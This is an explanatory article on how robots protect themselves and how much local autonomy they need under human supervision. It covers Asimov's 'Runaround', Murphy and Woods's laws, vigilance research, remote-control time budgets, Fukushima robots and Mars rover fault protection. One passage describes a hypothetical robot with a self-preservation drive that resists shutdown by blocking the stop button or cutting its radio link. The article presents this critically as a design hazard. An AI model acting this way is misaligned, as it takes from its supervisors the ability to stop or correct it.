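# Self-protection and local autonomy in robots under human supervision

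## What self-protection and human supervision mean for a robot

Designers of robots that work in dangerous or distant places face two connected questions. The first is whether a robot should protect itself, given that its owners may want to send it into danger. The second is how much local autonomy it needs when its supervisor is too slow or too far away to help. Local autonomy is the robot's authority to act on its own sensing without waiting for a human. Engineers have answered these questions differently for bomb-disposal robots, Mars rovers, factory arms, aircraft and driverless cars, but the best-known early answer comes from fiction.

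In 1942 the American writer Isaac Asimov published "Runaround", the short story that first spelled out his three laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the other two.

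The story takes place on Mercury, where two men send a robot nicknamed Speedy to fetch selenium for their failing life support. Obedience normally outranks self-protection, but Speedy was expensive, so its makers had strengthened the third law, which covers self-protection, and the order was given casually. The laws work like forces of varying strength. Close to the selenium, the danger (a toxic gas in The Conversation's retelling) pushes the robot away harder than the order pulls it in. Farther away, the order is stronger, so Speedy runs in a circle at the distance where the two balance. The men put down oxalic acid, which can also destroy the robot, but Speedy only shifts to a new balance. One of the men finally frees it by walking out into the deadly heat, because the first law requires Speedy to rescue him.

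### Functions and drives

Nothing malfunctions in Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround". Its robot, Speedy, has a self-preservation drive, a general motive to go on existing or working, which it weighs against its other goals in any situation. Most working robots have a much narrower self-protection function, a bounded, built-in behaviour that keeps the robot from damage. In a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, a sensor under the front edge detects a drop, such as a stair, and the software stops the wheels without weighing the machine's survival against cleaning the carpet.

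With this function, Speedy would have stopped at a fixed concentration of gas, reported the reading and waited. The men could then have decided whether to risk the robot for the selenium and, if so, sent Speedy in with an override, a human command that takes precedence over the robot's protective action.

A self-protection function covers only the hazards its designers thought of. A stair sensor, for example, does not protect a robot from a lit candle on the floor. A drive for self-protection could in principle cover dangers nobody foresaw, but it is hard to predict how strongly it will conflict with a particular order. Speedy's makers gave self-protection more weight because the hardware was expensive, and as a result the robot would not return.

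According to The Conversation's article, letting robots be destroyed in battle is not clearly wrong, because they have "no lives to lose". If that is right, the case for self-protection rests on the price of the machine, the work it still has to do and the people who depend on it. Something more important can outweigh any of these, and the robot's owners are usually better placed than the robot to judge when. The roboticists Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed replacing Asimov's third law with one that ties self-protection to a smooth transfer of control between robot and human.

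"Protecting itself" can also mean four different behaviours. A robot that refuses a damaging movement, like the vacuum cleaner at the stair, stays where it is, and the worst result is usually an unfinished job. A robot that withdraws needs more authority, because it chooses a new position and a person may be standing there. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) describes such a robot, a small drone that detects an approaching object by radar and moves out of its way. A robot that defends itself by force harms whoever threatens it, which Asimov's first law forbids when the threat is human. A robot that resists being switched off acts against its own supervisor, for instance by blocking the stop button or cutting the radio link that would carry the order.

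A machine can have one of these behaviours without the rest. The stair sensor doesn't make a vacuum cleaner guard its power switch. A general drive for self-preservation might well do so, because avoiding gas, fighting off a thief and keeping the power on are all ways of continuing to exist. Asimov's ranking of the laws should prevent the worst of this, since an order to shut down outranks the third law, but the same ranking failed to make Speedy fetch the selenium.

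### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers classify supervision by where the human stands relative to the "loop" in which the machine senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a human approves or commands the action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a human watches and can stop or overrule it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no human can intervene in time.

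In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe a self-driving car that provides an example of each mode. The car waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lane, so the driver is in the loop. It picks a route around a traffic jam unless the driver objects, which puts the driver on the loop. In an emergency, it brakes too fast for the driver to correct it. The mode therefore belongs to a particular function, and one machine can have several. However, a driver who can adjust the sensitivity of the emergency braking beforehand still has some control over it. Baum and Laux call this control "anticipatory" and count it as a form of being on the loop, even though the driver can do nothing at the moment of braking.

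They compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch. A widely used scale of automation has one level at which the computer acts only if the human approves, as at a gate, and a next level at which the human has a limited time to veto the action. If the human doesn't respond, the action is blocked at the first of these levels but goes ahead at the second. Which is safer depends on the action. A robot that needs permission to drive forward loses time if its supervisor is inattentive, but one that needs permission to brake may crash.

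Usage varies between fields, enough to cause real confusion:

- In aerospace control, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) uses "in the loop" in the approval sense, and considers it suited to decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory.
- *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) keeps the phrase for constant physical control, with a person driving a car as the example. Remote control can fall under either "in" or "on", depending on the technical set-up.
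- In machine learning, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, object that many systems with the label are the reverse: the human runs things and the AI helps.
- US weapons policy turns on who selects the target, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).
- Psychologists use "out of the loop" for a condition of the person, a supervisor who has lost track of what the machine is doing, even if the controls would still let them step in.

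Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would drop the loop metaphor for most AI decision systems, where they think it mainly serves to reassure. They accept it for robots because sensor readings flow to a controller, commands flow back to the motors, and a designer can extend that circuit through a person. But even for a robot, the label only indicates the person's place in the circuit, not whether they are paying attention.

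### Why watching is hard

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, gave the classic account of the problem. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. This tends to include watching for rare faults and taking over when one occurs, and people are bad at both.

Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention on a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skills also fade, so an expert who has only monitored a process for a long time may control it like a beginner, and must take over when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Operators also need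 time to work out what the process is doing. Those who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system has to act on very little information. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

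Later evidence mostly supports her. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), twelve volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. The autopilot made significant changes to altitude, speed, heading or flaps at intervals of 8 to 92 seconds, and the volunteers judged each change correct or incorrect. They reacted more slowly after longer waits. The sample is small, but even the longest wait was much shorter than the supervisor of a reliable robot might face. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) reports that as the level of automation rises, routine performance improves, while people get significantly worse at monitoring and at reacting to failures, a broader pattern known as the "lumberjack analogy".

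Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in performance over time one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but say that more than 75 years of work have not settled its cause. On one account, attention is a limited resource that runs down. On another, people keep weighing the task against other things they could be thinking about, and their attention drifts when something else seems more worthwhile. Experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced the decline favour the second account. This matters to control room designers because they can perhaps make a dull job more engaging, but they cannot increase the amount of attention staff have.

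The psychologist Peter Hancock has a more radical objection, that the decline in vigilance is a product of the laboratory, where experimenters impose an artificial vigil on people. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that drivers of automated cars also get worse at detecting critical events in realistic conditions, and that surveillance and military monitoring show similar declines. The objection seems much weaker for robots anyway, because supervising a machine that nearly always works is also an imposed vigil.

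Attentive supervisors can also intervene late because they wait to see whether the robot will recover by itself. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one participant left a robot stuck against a wall for 10 to 20 seconds before stepping in, since it sometimes freed itself in that time. Experts allowed the robot more time on its own than novices did. Waiting is sensible when a robot is stuck, but it could let a robot heading for a ledge fall off.

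A visible failure does not seem to make supervisors more careful for long. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested people supervising software agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, and the paper treats the effect as suggestive.

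### The time-budget test

Whether a human can protect a robot is also a matter of arithmetic. The time budget is the time between the first sign of a danger and the last moment at which acting still prevents the harm. Within it the robot's signal has to reach the human, the human has to notice the danger and decide what to do, and the command has to travel back. A robot's designer can rely on the human only if

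$$t_{\text{link out}} + t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{link back}} < T_{\text{budget}}$$

A supervisor whose veto window is shorter than the sum on the left is out of the loop, whatever the system's documentation calls it.

Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a robot travelling at 2 m/s sees an obstacle 3 m ahead and can brake at 3 m/s². Its stopping distance is $v^2/2a = 4/6 \approx 0.67$ m, so it can travel another 2.33 m, which takes 1.17 s, before it must brake. If a remote operator controls the brakes, the picture takes 0.2 s to arrive, the operator needs 1.0 s to notice the obstacle and 0.8 s to decide, and the command takes 0.1 s to return, for a total of 2.1 s. The robot hits the obstacle at full speed after 1.5 s, 0.6 s before the command arrives. An onboard reflex that needs 0.1 s stops the robot about 2 m short of the obstacle.

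The designer could also slow the robot down. A slower robot takes longer to cover the same ground and needs less distance to brake. The operator is just fast enough when $2.1v + v^2/6 = 3$, which gives a speed of just under 1.3 m/s.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Time budget | Operator (2.1 s) | Onboard reflex (0.1 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.17 m | 2.83 s | in time | in time |
| 1.29 m/s | 0.28 m | 2.11 s | in time, barely | in time |
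| 2.0 m/s | 0.67 m | 1.17 s | too late | in time |
| 3.0 m/s | 1.50 m | 0.50 s | too late | in time |
| 4.0 m/s | 2.67 m | 0.08 s | too late | too late |

So driving more slowly is an alternative to autonomy, but a trip takes about 55 per cent longer at 1.29 m/s than at 2 m/s, and the operator cannot be inattentive even for a moment.

The bottom row shows that onboard reflexes also take time. For a vehicle to stop in front of an obstacle, *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) requires the stopping distance to fit within the range at which the sensors always detect an obstacle, minus the distance the vehicle travels while its computer works. The designer has to assume that an obstacle is just beyond that detection range.

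Measurements on real networks suggest that the human operator is often the slowest part of a remote-control system. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) tested teleoperation, in which a human directly controls a robot's movements from a distance, with a car on a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg. Video took 202 milliseconds on average to get from the scene to the operator's screen, though their method was accurate only to about 50 milliseconds. A command and its reply took 47 milliseconds, and the steering could lag by up to 750 milliseconds. They judged the system safe only below 20 km/h, without counting the operator's reaction time.

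The closest figures for takeover times come from people in automated cars who have to take back the wheel. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, found an average of 2.72 s across studies, with individual study means from 0.69 s to 19.79 s. In a virtual-reality experiment, *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) found an average of 2.63 s for expected takeovers and 3.55 s for unexpected ones, and treated 3.55 s as the threshold for a safe takeover. An average is a poor threshold because many drivers will take longer.

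*Introducing ROADS* (2025) compares ways to control automated vehicles remotely at road works. It cites earlier work by Cummings and colleagues, which argues that expecting a remote operator to take over within seconds at high speed would be unsafe, so operators should take over only when a vehicle is moving at under 10 miles per hour or has already stopped at the roadside. The paper therefore favours remote assistance, in which the operator plans a short stretch of route and the vehicle keeps control of its own speed and brakes.

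Slowing down gives more time to respond to a wall or a ledge, but it helps much less when the danger is itself moving, because the robot controls only its own part of the closing speed. Some machines cannot stop at all; Bainbridge's example was an aircraft in flight. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

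## Bomb-disposal and disaster robots that may be lost

Bomb squads send a robot up to a suspicious package so that no technician has to go. Its owners accept that an explosion may destroy it. In 2009 Murphy, a specialist in rescue robots, and Woods, who studied automation safety, argued that such robots still need self-protection, which many designers had left out because the robots were considered expendable.

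### The reflexes that designers left out

Murphy and Woods observed that robots for bomb squads and the military ran entirely by teleoperation, and that the operator bore full responsibility for keeping the machine safe. The operator was badly placed to do this, because the picture from the robot arrived late and through a poor interface, and the operator might be tired, overloaded or under great stress. They compared the robot to an astronaut on a planet's surface who has to ask mission control for permission to duck. An astronaut in that position would fail the time-budget test however attentive mission control was.

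Engineers have known since the 1960s how to build the remedy, guarded motion, in which the human drives but onboard software blocks dangerous moves, such as a collision, unless the human explicitly orders them. By the late 1980s they had turned it into reflexes that a robot could carry out on its own. Yet many robots could not fully protect themselves, even though a far cheaper robot vacuum cleaner could detect a stair. Murphy and Woods explained that reflexes need extra sensors, which raise the price, and that customers would not pay for them because they were far too confident that trouble rarely arises. The point about customers was an impression from experience, without figures to support it.

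They then wrote three laws as alternatives to Asimov's. The first forbids humans to deploy a robot unless the human and the robot together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires the robot to respond to humans as appropriate for their roles, so it might ignore a hacker. The third requires the robot to have enough "situated autonomy", their name for local autonomy, to protect itself, as long as it does so in a way that transfers control smoothly to others and respects the first two laws.

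Asimov only ranked a robot's self-protection below obedience, but Murphy and Woods made it conditional on someone else being able to take over. In Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods gave the example of a robot that should not drive off a ledge unless a human needs it to. A robot built on this principle would have to stop where the operator could either back it up or send it over.

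Murphy and Woods wanted designers to identify in advance the kinds of situation that call for a transfer of control, and to specify how the transfer should happen in each, to avoid the sudden takeovers that Bainbridge described. This makes the design harder, because a robot with more authority to act alone also has to coordinate better with people.

The three laws of responsible robotics came out of fieldwork. In *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a blog post from the rescue robotics centre CRASAR, Murphy recalled that rescue robots had problems with movement, sensing and communication, but that the worst limit was their poor fit with the people using them.

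### How ground robots fail

Field records give some idea of how much reflexes could have helped. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) draws on ten studies of 15 models of unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) that rescuers or soldiers had used or tested. One covered the rescue work at the World Trade Center. On average the robots ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures, and one study recorded 35 failures in 32 days.

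If failures occur at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one during a mission of $t$ hours is $1 - e^{-t/M}$, where $M$ is the average time between failures in hours. For a two-hour mission, the chance is about 28 per cent when $M$ is 6 and about 10 per cent when $M$ is 20.

Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, classified 44 examples of failure from 13 studies, and reported from earlier data that crews could repair two-thirds of failures in the field. In another data set, 94 per cent of failures halted the robot's task until someone repaired the robot. A field repair requires someone to reach the robot, so if a track comes off next to a live bomb or in a contaminated building, that may be enough to lose the machine.

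The causes of failure varied between studies. In one, half the failures were in the effectors, the parts that move the robot or handle objects, while in another 54 per cent were in the control system. Guarded motion might keep a robot off some of the ground that breaks tracks, but it can't repair a track or steady an unstable controller. Short wireless range was also a common cause, and a rule for what the robot should do when it loses the signal would help directly with that.

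Among the human errors Carlson examined, slips were more common than mistakes. In a slip, the operator intends the right action but performs another, such as pushing the joystick the wrong way, whereas in a mistake the intention is wrong. This is encouraging for guarded motion, because software can block a movement the operator never meant to make. Guarded motion is less likely to prevent mistakes, because an operator who has misjudged the situation may well override the block.

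The 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, organised by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, put operators under more pressure. Robots had an hour to complete a disaster course in which they drove a car, got out of it, opened a door, turned a valve, used a drill, crossed rubble and climbed stairs, while their operators worked from a distance. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected reports from the teams and studied the videos for their paper *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*

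Each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues found no sign that robots fell because they moved too fast to control, but operators made errors under time pressure even after months of practice. Some falls had other causes. One robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm, and a software bug that extensive testing had missed helped bring down another on the stairs. Atkeson and colleagues had entered the contest expecting the robots to be the problem, but came away thinking it was the operators. Their evidence comes from reports that the teams volunteered, so it doesn't give a reliable percentage for operator error.

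Most of the humanoid robots fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* describes one that fell while getting out of the car and leaked hydraulic fluid. The operators also got less practice because the robots were fragile. Two teams skipped most of the tasks at the rehearsal, where the rules did not allow safety ropes. Atkeson and colleagues, who were on one of those teams, explained that they expected a fall to wreck their robot.

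Their team, WPI-CMU, got through the finals without a fall, partly thanks to a reflex. The software tracked the robot's "capture point", roughly the spot where it would have to put its foot to come to rest. In a simple model, with the centre of mass at height $h$ above the ground and moving at speed $v$, that point lies

$$v\sqrt{h/g}$$

ahead of the centre of mass, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If $h$ is 1 m and $v$ is 0.3 m/s, the distance is about 10 cm. A robot whose centre of mass is still 5 cm inside the edge of its foot would look stable to a sensor that ignored speed, although its capture point is already about 5 cm outside. The team also corrected the capture point for outside forces, such as the push of a wall against a drill.

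When this estimate indicated that the robot was about to fall, the robot froze. During the drill task, it nearly pushed itself over, stopped, and stayed still until the operator moved it back to a balanced posture by hand. In a rehearsal, it caught on a door frame while stepping sideways, and the controller kept both feet on the ground instead of lifting one on schedule.

The reflex only had to stop the robot early enough, not work out how to drill a wall or get through a door. Atkeson and colleagues found that stopping gave the remote operator enough time to intervene, because the operator then had as long as the robot could stand still instead of perhaps a second. This is close to what Murphy and Woods had asked for, though the evidence is one robot's performance as described by its own builders, who had also chosen to go slowly. The second-place team, IHMC, used a similar handover in which,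 according to The Robot Report, the operator could take control whenever the robot seemed unable to work out what to do.

### Fukushima Daiichi

After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), needed machines for places where radiation kept people out. Quince, a tracked robot weighing 26 kg, was among the earliest. It failed in an early attempt to install a gauge for the contaminated water in the basement of Unit 2. Deccan Herald reported that a drone helicopter also failed and made an emergency landing on a reactor roof.

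Quince's protection came mostly from its construction. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it could survive a two-metre drop, and for Fukushima its engineers replaced a camera that had moving parts with a fixed one and tested electrical components with gamma rays. They expected radiation to prevent maintenance and thought novice operators might damage the robot. They also added a communications cable because the robot could not receive wireless signals inside the reactor buildings.

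On 20 October 2011, Quince got stuck on the third floor of the Unit 2 reactor building because of a problem with its cable. Nuclear Engineering International says that the cable snagged, whereas the article *Japan's Robots* says that it snapped. They may both be right, since Asahi Asia & Japan Watch's *Disaster relief robot Quince stuck in Fukushima reactor* reports that the robot stopped on its way back out and lost contact later, as one would expect if the cable first snagged and then snapped.

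TEPCO lost Quince but still got radiation readings from its survey of the area around a planned gas control system. Modern Power Systems reports that they rose from 9 millisieverts an hour on the first floor to 40 on the third. (Millisieverts measure the radiation dose to a person.) Anyone who went to free the robot would have been exposed to this radiation. Two successors followed in February 2012, both with an automatic cable winder, a very narrow self-protection function aimed at the hazard that had stranded Quince. A reflex against collisions would probably not have helped Quince, because the danger lay in the cable behind it.

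The harder job is to retrieve the fuel debris, the melted fuel mixed with other material at the bottom of the reactors. After several failed attempts, TEPCO retrieved its first sample from Unit 2 on 7 November 2024 and a second on 22 April 2025, according to *Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi NPS* by Japan's Ministry of the Environment. The Independent reported that problems with the order of the device's pipes and with its cameras had delayed the first retrieval by several months. TEPCO suspended the attempt in September 2024 when two cameras stopped working. The two samples together weigh about 0.9 grams, and TerraDaily reports that around 880 tonnes of hazardous material remain in the plant.

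The next machine is much larger, a robotic arm with 18 axes that is 22 metres long and weighs 4.6 tonnes (IRID, 2026). It enters the reactor's containment vessel through an existing opening, with a gap of only 10 to 20 mm. If it got stuck there, TEPCO would lose both the arm and the route that its successor would need.

In April 2026 TEPCO (2026) planned to start work inside the reactor that summer, but by the end of July one of the brakes meant to keep its robot arm safe had a fault. Each joint has a brake that locks it when the power is off, using a permanent magnet to hold a metal plate in place. When the power comes on, an electromagnet cancels the magnet's pull and a spring draws the plate away. Standing still is therefore the arm's safe state when something goes wrong. TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026) reports that the third joint's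 brake would not release, even when engineers raised the voltage or shook the motor, and that the motor needed replacing.

Fortunately, the arm was still outside, in its metal enclosure, with the valve to the reactor closed. Had the brake seized inside the vessel with the joint bent, the arm might not have fitted back through the opening. TEPCO's plans deal with this danger in several ways:

- Operators monitor the electric current in the joint motors so that they can withdraw the arm before a part fails.
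- When the arm has to stay inside the vessel, they straighten it, which makes it easier to pull out in an emergency.
- If every camera on the arm fails, they can withdraw it with a control program and a virtual model of the surroundings. TEPCO has tested this.
- If the tip fails, they cut it off and recover the rest, which ends the investigation.
- If they can't recover the arm, they consider cutting it away, which would take a long time.

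TEPCO has planned to sacrifice the tip to save the arm and, if necessary, the arm to save the rest of the system. This requires very little local autonomy, because operators run movement programs they have verified on full-size mock-ups, and people decide when to withdraw. That is reasonable for an arm that can hold still while its operators think. A robot can therefore be well protected without deciding much for itself, provided its operators have time and the communication link holds.

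Yomiuri Shimbun's *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026) reports that the robot arm entered Unit 2 at Fukushima Daiichi on 2 October 2026, after four postponements. According to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*, the work should take about half a year. The arm will first cut away rails and cables with water jets, and it should collect several grams of debris in 2027.

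Robots with more autonomy may follow. Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, citing the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, reports that the government and TEPCO plan to set up a consortium this year on AI that controls robots autonomously. Candidates include drones that survey buildings and arms that cut pipes. A robot that finds its own way through a reactor building will need a rule for when to turn back.

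### When the link fails

A robot that works in buildings and rubble will lose its signal sooner or later, though no one can predict exactly where. In 2009 Murphy and Woods complained that reliable behaviour for this case, such as returning home, was still not standard in robots.

The robot first has to detect that it has lost contact with the operator. Usually the operator's station sends a regular message, and the robot treats the link as lost if none arrives within a set time. The longer this timeout, the farther the robot travels before it reacts. At 1.6 m/s, Quince's top speed, it would travel 0.8 m in half a second and 8 m in five seconds. With a very short timeout, however, every brief signal dropout interrupts the work.

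Stopping is the simplest response to a lost link. At the DARPA finals, as Atkeson and colleagues understood it, the robot CHIMP lost its link while driving and crashed the car, when it could easily have stopped by itself. Their own robot lost its link for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, where it was safe but used up competition time. Outside a competition, a robot that drives round a corner out of radio range and stops will stay out of range until someone fetches it, and it may block the corridor in the meantime. A flying robot would have to land, possibly on a reactor roof.

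A robot can also retrace its path to the last place where it had a signal, which has a good chance of restoring contact because the link worked there a short time ago. But the robot needs an accurate record of its path, and small errors in its position estimate add up. Shifted rubble or a closed door may also block the way back. A robot with a cable must reel it in while backing up or risk driving over it, and Quince got stuck on the way out even though its operators were in contact with it. The robot also moves while nobody is watching, and a person may have stepped in behind it.

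Returning all the way home after losing signal suits a drone over open ground, which can climb above obstacles and fly back. Indoors, walls usually block the direct route. Going home also ends a mission that might have continued after a short wait, and it can put people at risk. A bomb-disposal robot that is gripping a device when its signal drops would carry it back to the people it was supposed to keep at a distance. A robot that has been in a reactor may spread contamination.

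Designers can combine the three responses. A robot that loses its link might stop at once, wait 30 seconds, retrace its path until the signal returns, and head home only when its battery runs low. Bomb technicians would want an exception for a robot with something in its gripper. An override can't reach a robot that has lost its link, so the operator has to choose the sequence before the robot leaves, which Baum and Laux would call anticipatory control.

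### What a reflex is worth

Besides requiring sensors, reflexes sometimes stop a robot that is in no danger. Breaking Defense (2020) quoted Jeffery Langhout, the director of the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center, as saying that no sensor could tell a shallow puddle from one eight feet deep. A cautious robot would stop at both. Murphy described a robot that avoided people because it avoided sources of heat. A researcher on its team claimed that avoiding people meant it obeyed Asimov's first law. A rescue robot that avoided heat would steer away from survivors.

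Some illustrative figures show when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose that a robot costs \$200,000 and that, without reflexes, its owners lose it on 10 per cent of missions. A reflex cuts this to 6 per cent but wrongly aborts 3 per cent of missions. If $R$ is the price of the robot and $V$ the value of a completed mission, the average gain per mission is

$$0.04R - 0.03V$$

| Value of the mission | Saved on robots | Lost through aborts | Net gain per mission |
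|---|---|---|---|
| \$50,000 | \$8,000 | \$1,500 | \$6,500 |
| \$267,000 | \$8,000 | \$8,000 | about 0 |
| \$1,000,000 | \$8,000 | \$30,000 | −\$22,000 |

For routine work, the reflex soon pays for itself. If its sensors cost \$20,000, four missions at \$50,000 cover them. But overconfidence could put customers off. A buyer who believes the reflex would cut the chance of losing the robot from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent expects to save \$800 a mission and lose \$1,500, so it is sensible, given that belief, to leave the reflex out. If the true chance of loss without it is 10 per cent, the buyer gives up an average of \$6,500 a mission.

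The thesis *Planning to Fail* argues more generally that, where some unreliability is acceptable, designers can save money by making a robot "just reliable enough" to complete its mission.

For a \$1 million mission the reflex looks like a bad bargain, but this depends on an assumption, that the loss of a robot costs only the robot. That roughly fits Quince, which got stuck after it had taken its readings. A robot lost on the way in takes the mission with it. If a share $q$ of losses also ruins the mission, the gain becomes

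$$0.04(R + qV) - 0.03V$$

With $q$ at one half, the reflex costs only \$2,000 on a \$1 million mission, and once $q$ reaches three quarters it saves money at any mission value. If each lost robot also does \$1 million of damage by blocking the route for later robots, the reflex saves \$48,000 a mission even with $q$ at zero, against the \$30,000 lost through aborts. TEPCO's position with the arm is probably closer to this case than to the simple calculation that ignores blocked routes.

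The figures change from one mission to the next, sometimes within the same day, and the robot usually has no way of knowing them. It can measure its distance from a ledge but can't tell whether someone lies injured below, so the operator needs to be able to override the reflex. Over 1,000 missions worth \$1 million each, the reflex saves 40 robots, worth \$8 million, but wrongly aborts 30 missions, worth \$30 million. Without an override, it therefore loses \$22 million. If the operator can override the reflex and complete 22 of those 30 missions without losing a robot, the reflex breaks even, and if the operator can complete more than 22, it saves money.

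To rescue a mission, the operator has to judge whether the robot was right to stop, so the robot should send the picture of the puddle with the alarm. Murphy and Woods's second law also bears on who may order an override, since a bystander who can send a robot over a ledge is a hazard. The override also shouldn't be too easy to use. Trained people in a hurry made the errors at the DARPA finals, and if such people dismiss every alarm out of habit, the chance of losing the robot goes back to 10 per cent. Atkeson and colleagues suggested that the best interface might be a large green "go" button and a much larger red one for stopping. An override would be safer on a separate control that unlocks a single movement and then restores the protection.

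## Mars rovers and spacecraft beyond the reach of quick help

The operator of a bomb-disposal robot can override its reflexes because a command reaches it almost at once. A radio signal between Earth and Mars takes about 3 minutes each way when the planets are closest and about 22 minutes when they are farthest apart. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs NASA's Mars rovers, gives the average distance as 225 million kilometres. At that distance, a picture of a hazard and the command to stop together take 25 minutes to travel. A rover that starts to tip over has perhaps a second or two, so control from Earth fails the time-budget test by a factor of about a thousand.

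Slowing down can help a remote operator on Earth cope with signal delay, but it is hardly practical on Mars. Curiosity, a NASA rover that landed in 2012, has a top speed of 4.2 cm/s, at which it would cover 63 m in 25 minutes. To cover only 1 m in that time, it would have to drive at 0.7 mm/s, and a 100 m drive would take about 42 hours. Rankin, Maimone and colleagues (2020) explain in *Driving Curiosity* that the operations team therefore relies on the rover's own software to keep it out of unsafe states during a drive.

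### Moving, waiting and supervising

Engineers studied the effect of delay before there were any rovers on Mars. In the 1960s William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology looked at how people control a distant mechanical arm when the picture comes back late. Operators made a small movement, stopped, waited to see the result, and then moved again. They could do quite intricate work this way, but each wait added to the time. If $T_0$ is the time the task takes without delay, $N$ the number of waits and $d$ the round-trip delay, the total is roughly

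$$T = T_0 + Nd$$

Suppose a task done with a remotely controlled arm takes two minutes without delay, and the operator must stop ten times to wait for a signal to make the round trip. If the arm is on the Moon, where the round trip takes about 2.6 seconds, the waits add 26 seconds. If it is on Mars, at the average distance, they add more than four hours. Later experiments found that delay did the most harm to the parts of a task that needed the greatest precision, presumably because the operator has to look most often during those parts.

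An operator can't shorten $d$ but can reduce $N$ by giving the machine more to do between looks. This is the idea of supervisory control, in which the human sets goals and the machine does the fast sensing and correcting needed to reach them. Supervisory control also addresses a weakness of moving and waiting, which is that the wait is safe only if nothing happens during it. A stopped arm usually stays where it is, but a rover on loose sand may slide.

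Mars rover teams work as supervisors. Planners study images of the terrain and lay out a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 m apart. They send the plan to the rover, which drives the route without human intervention, and they see the result afterwards.

### From a tripped limit to safe mode

A spacecraft's self-protection function is called fault protection, and it works in stages. Software monitors compare measurements such as temperatures, voltages and motor currents with thresholds. Often a reading has to stay beyond its threshold for some time before the software responds, so that one noisy measurement doesn't interrupt the mission. If the fault persists, the software tries a local response, such as switching off the affected part or changing to a spare.

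When a fault needs human attention, the craft enters a safe state called safe mode. It stops its task, turns off what it doesn't need to save power, moves into an orientation that keeps it from overheating or freezing, sets up a radio link and waits for instructions from Earth. NASA (1999) described software that does this as standard on all its robotic planetary spacecraft.

Cassini, which NASA launched towards Saturn in 1997, went through these stages several times. In 2001 its main computer detected that the backup computer was repeatedly resetting itself and put the craft into safe mode. Engineers traced the trouble to a table missing from the backup's memory, according to NASA's *Significant Event Report for Week Ending 5/18/2001* (2001). In 2007 a power switch turned itself off and cut the supply to the radio amplifier. The Planetary Society's *Update on Cassini's safing situation*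 recounts that the craft detected the loss, cancelled its programs, collected basic data on its condition and tried to contact Earth.

Like the DARPA robot that stopped moving, Cassini left the diagnosis to people. But safe mode involves far more than stopping, because a spacecraft that merely shut down might freeze, lose power or point its antenna away from Earth. Losing contact is less of an emergency for a spacecraft than for a robot in a basement, because a spacecraft has to work unattended for long periods anyway.

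### Tilt, slip and motor current

Rovers also have limits related to the ground, including one on slip, the share of commanded movement that the wheels lose. If Curiosity turns its wheels enough to drive 1 m straight ahead but moves only 40 cm, its slip is 60 per cent. The rover measures slip by visual odometry, in which it photographs the terrain before and after a short step and calculates its movement from features that appear in both sets of pictures.

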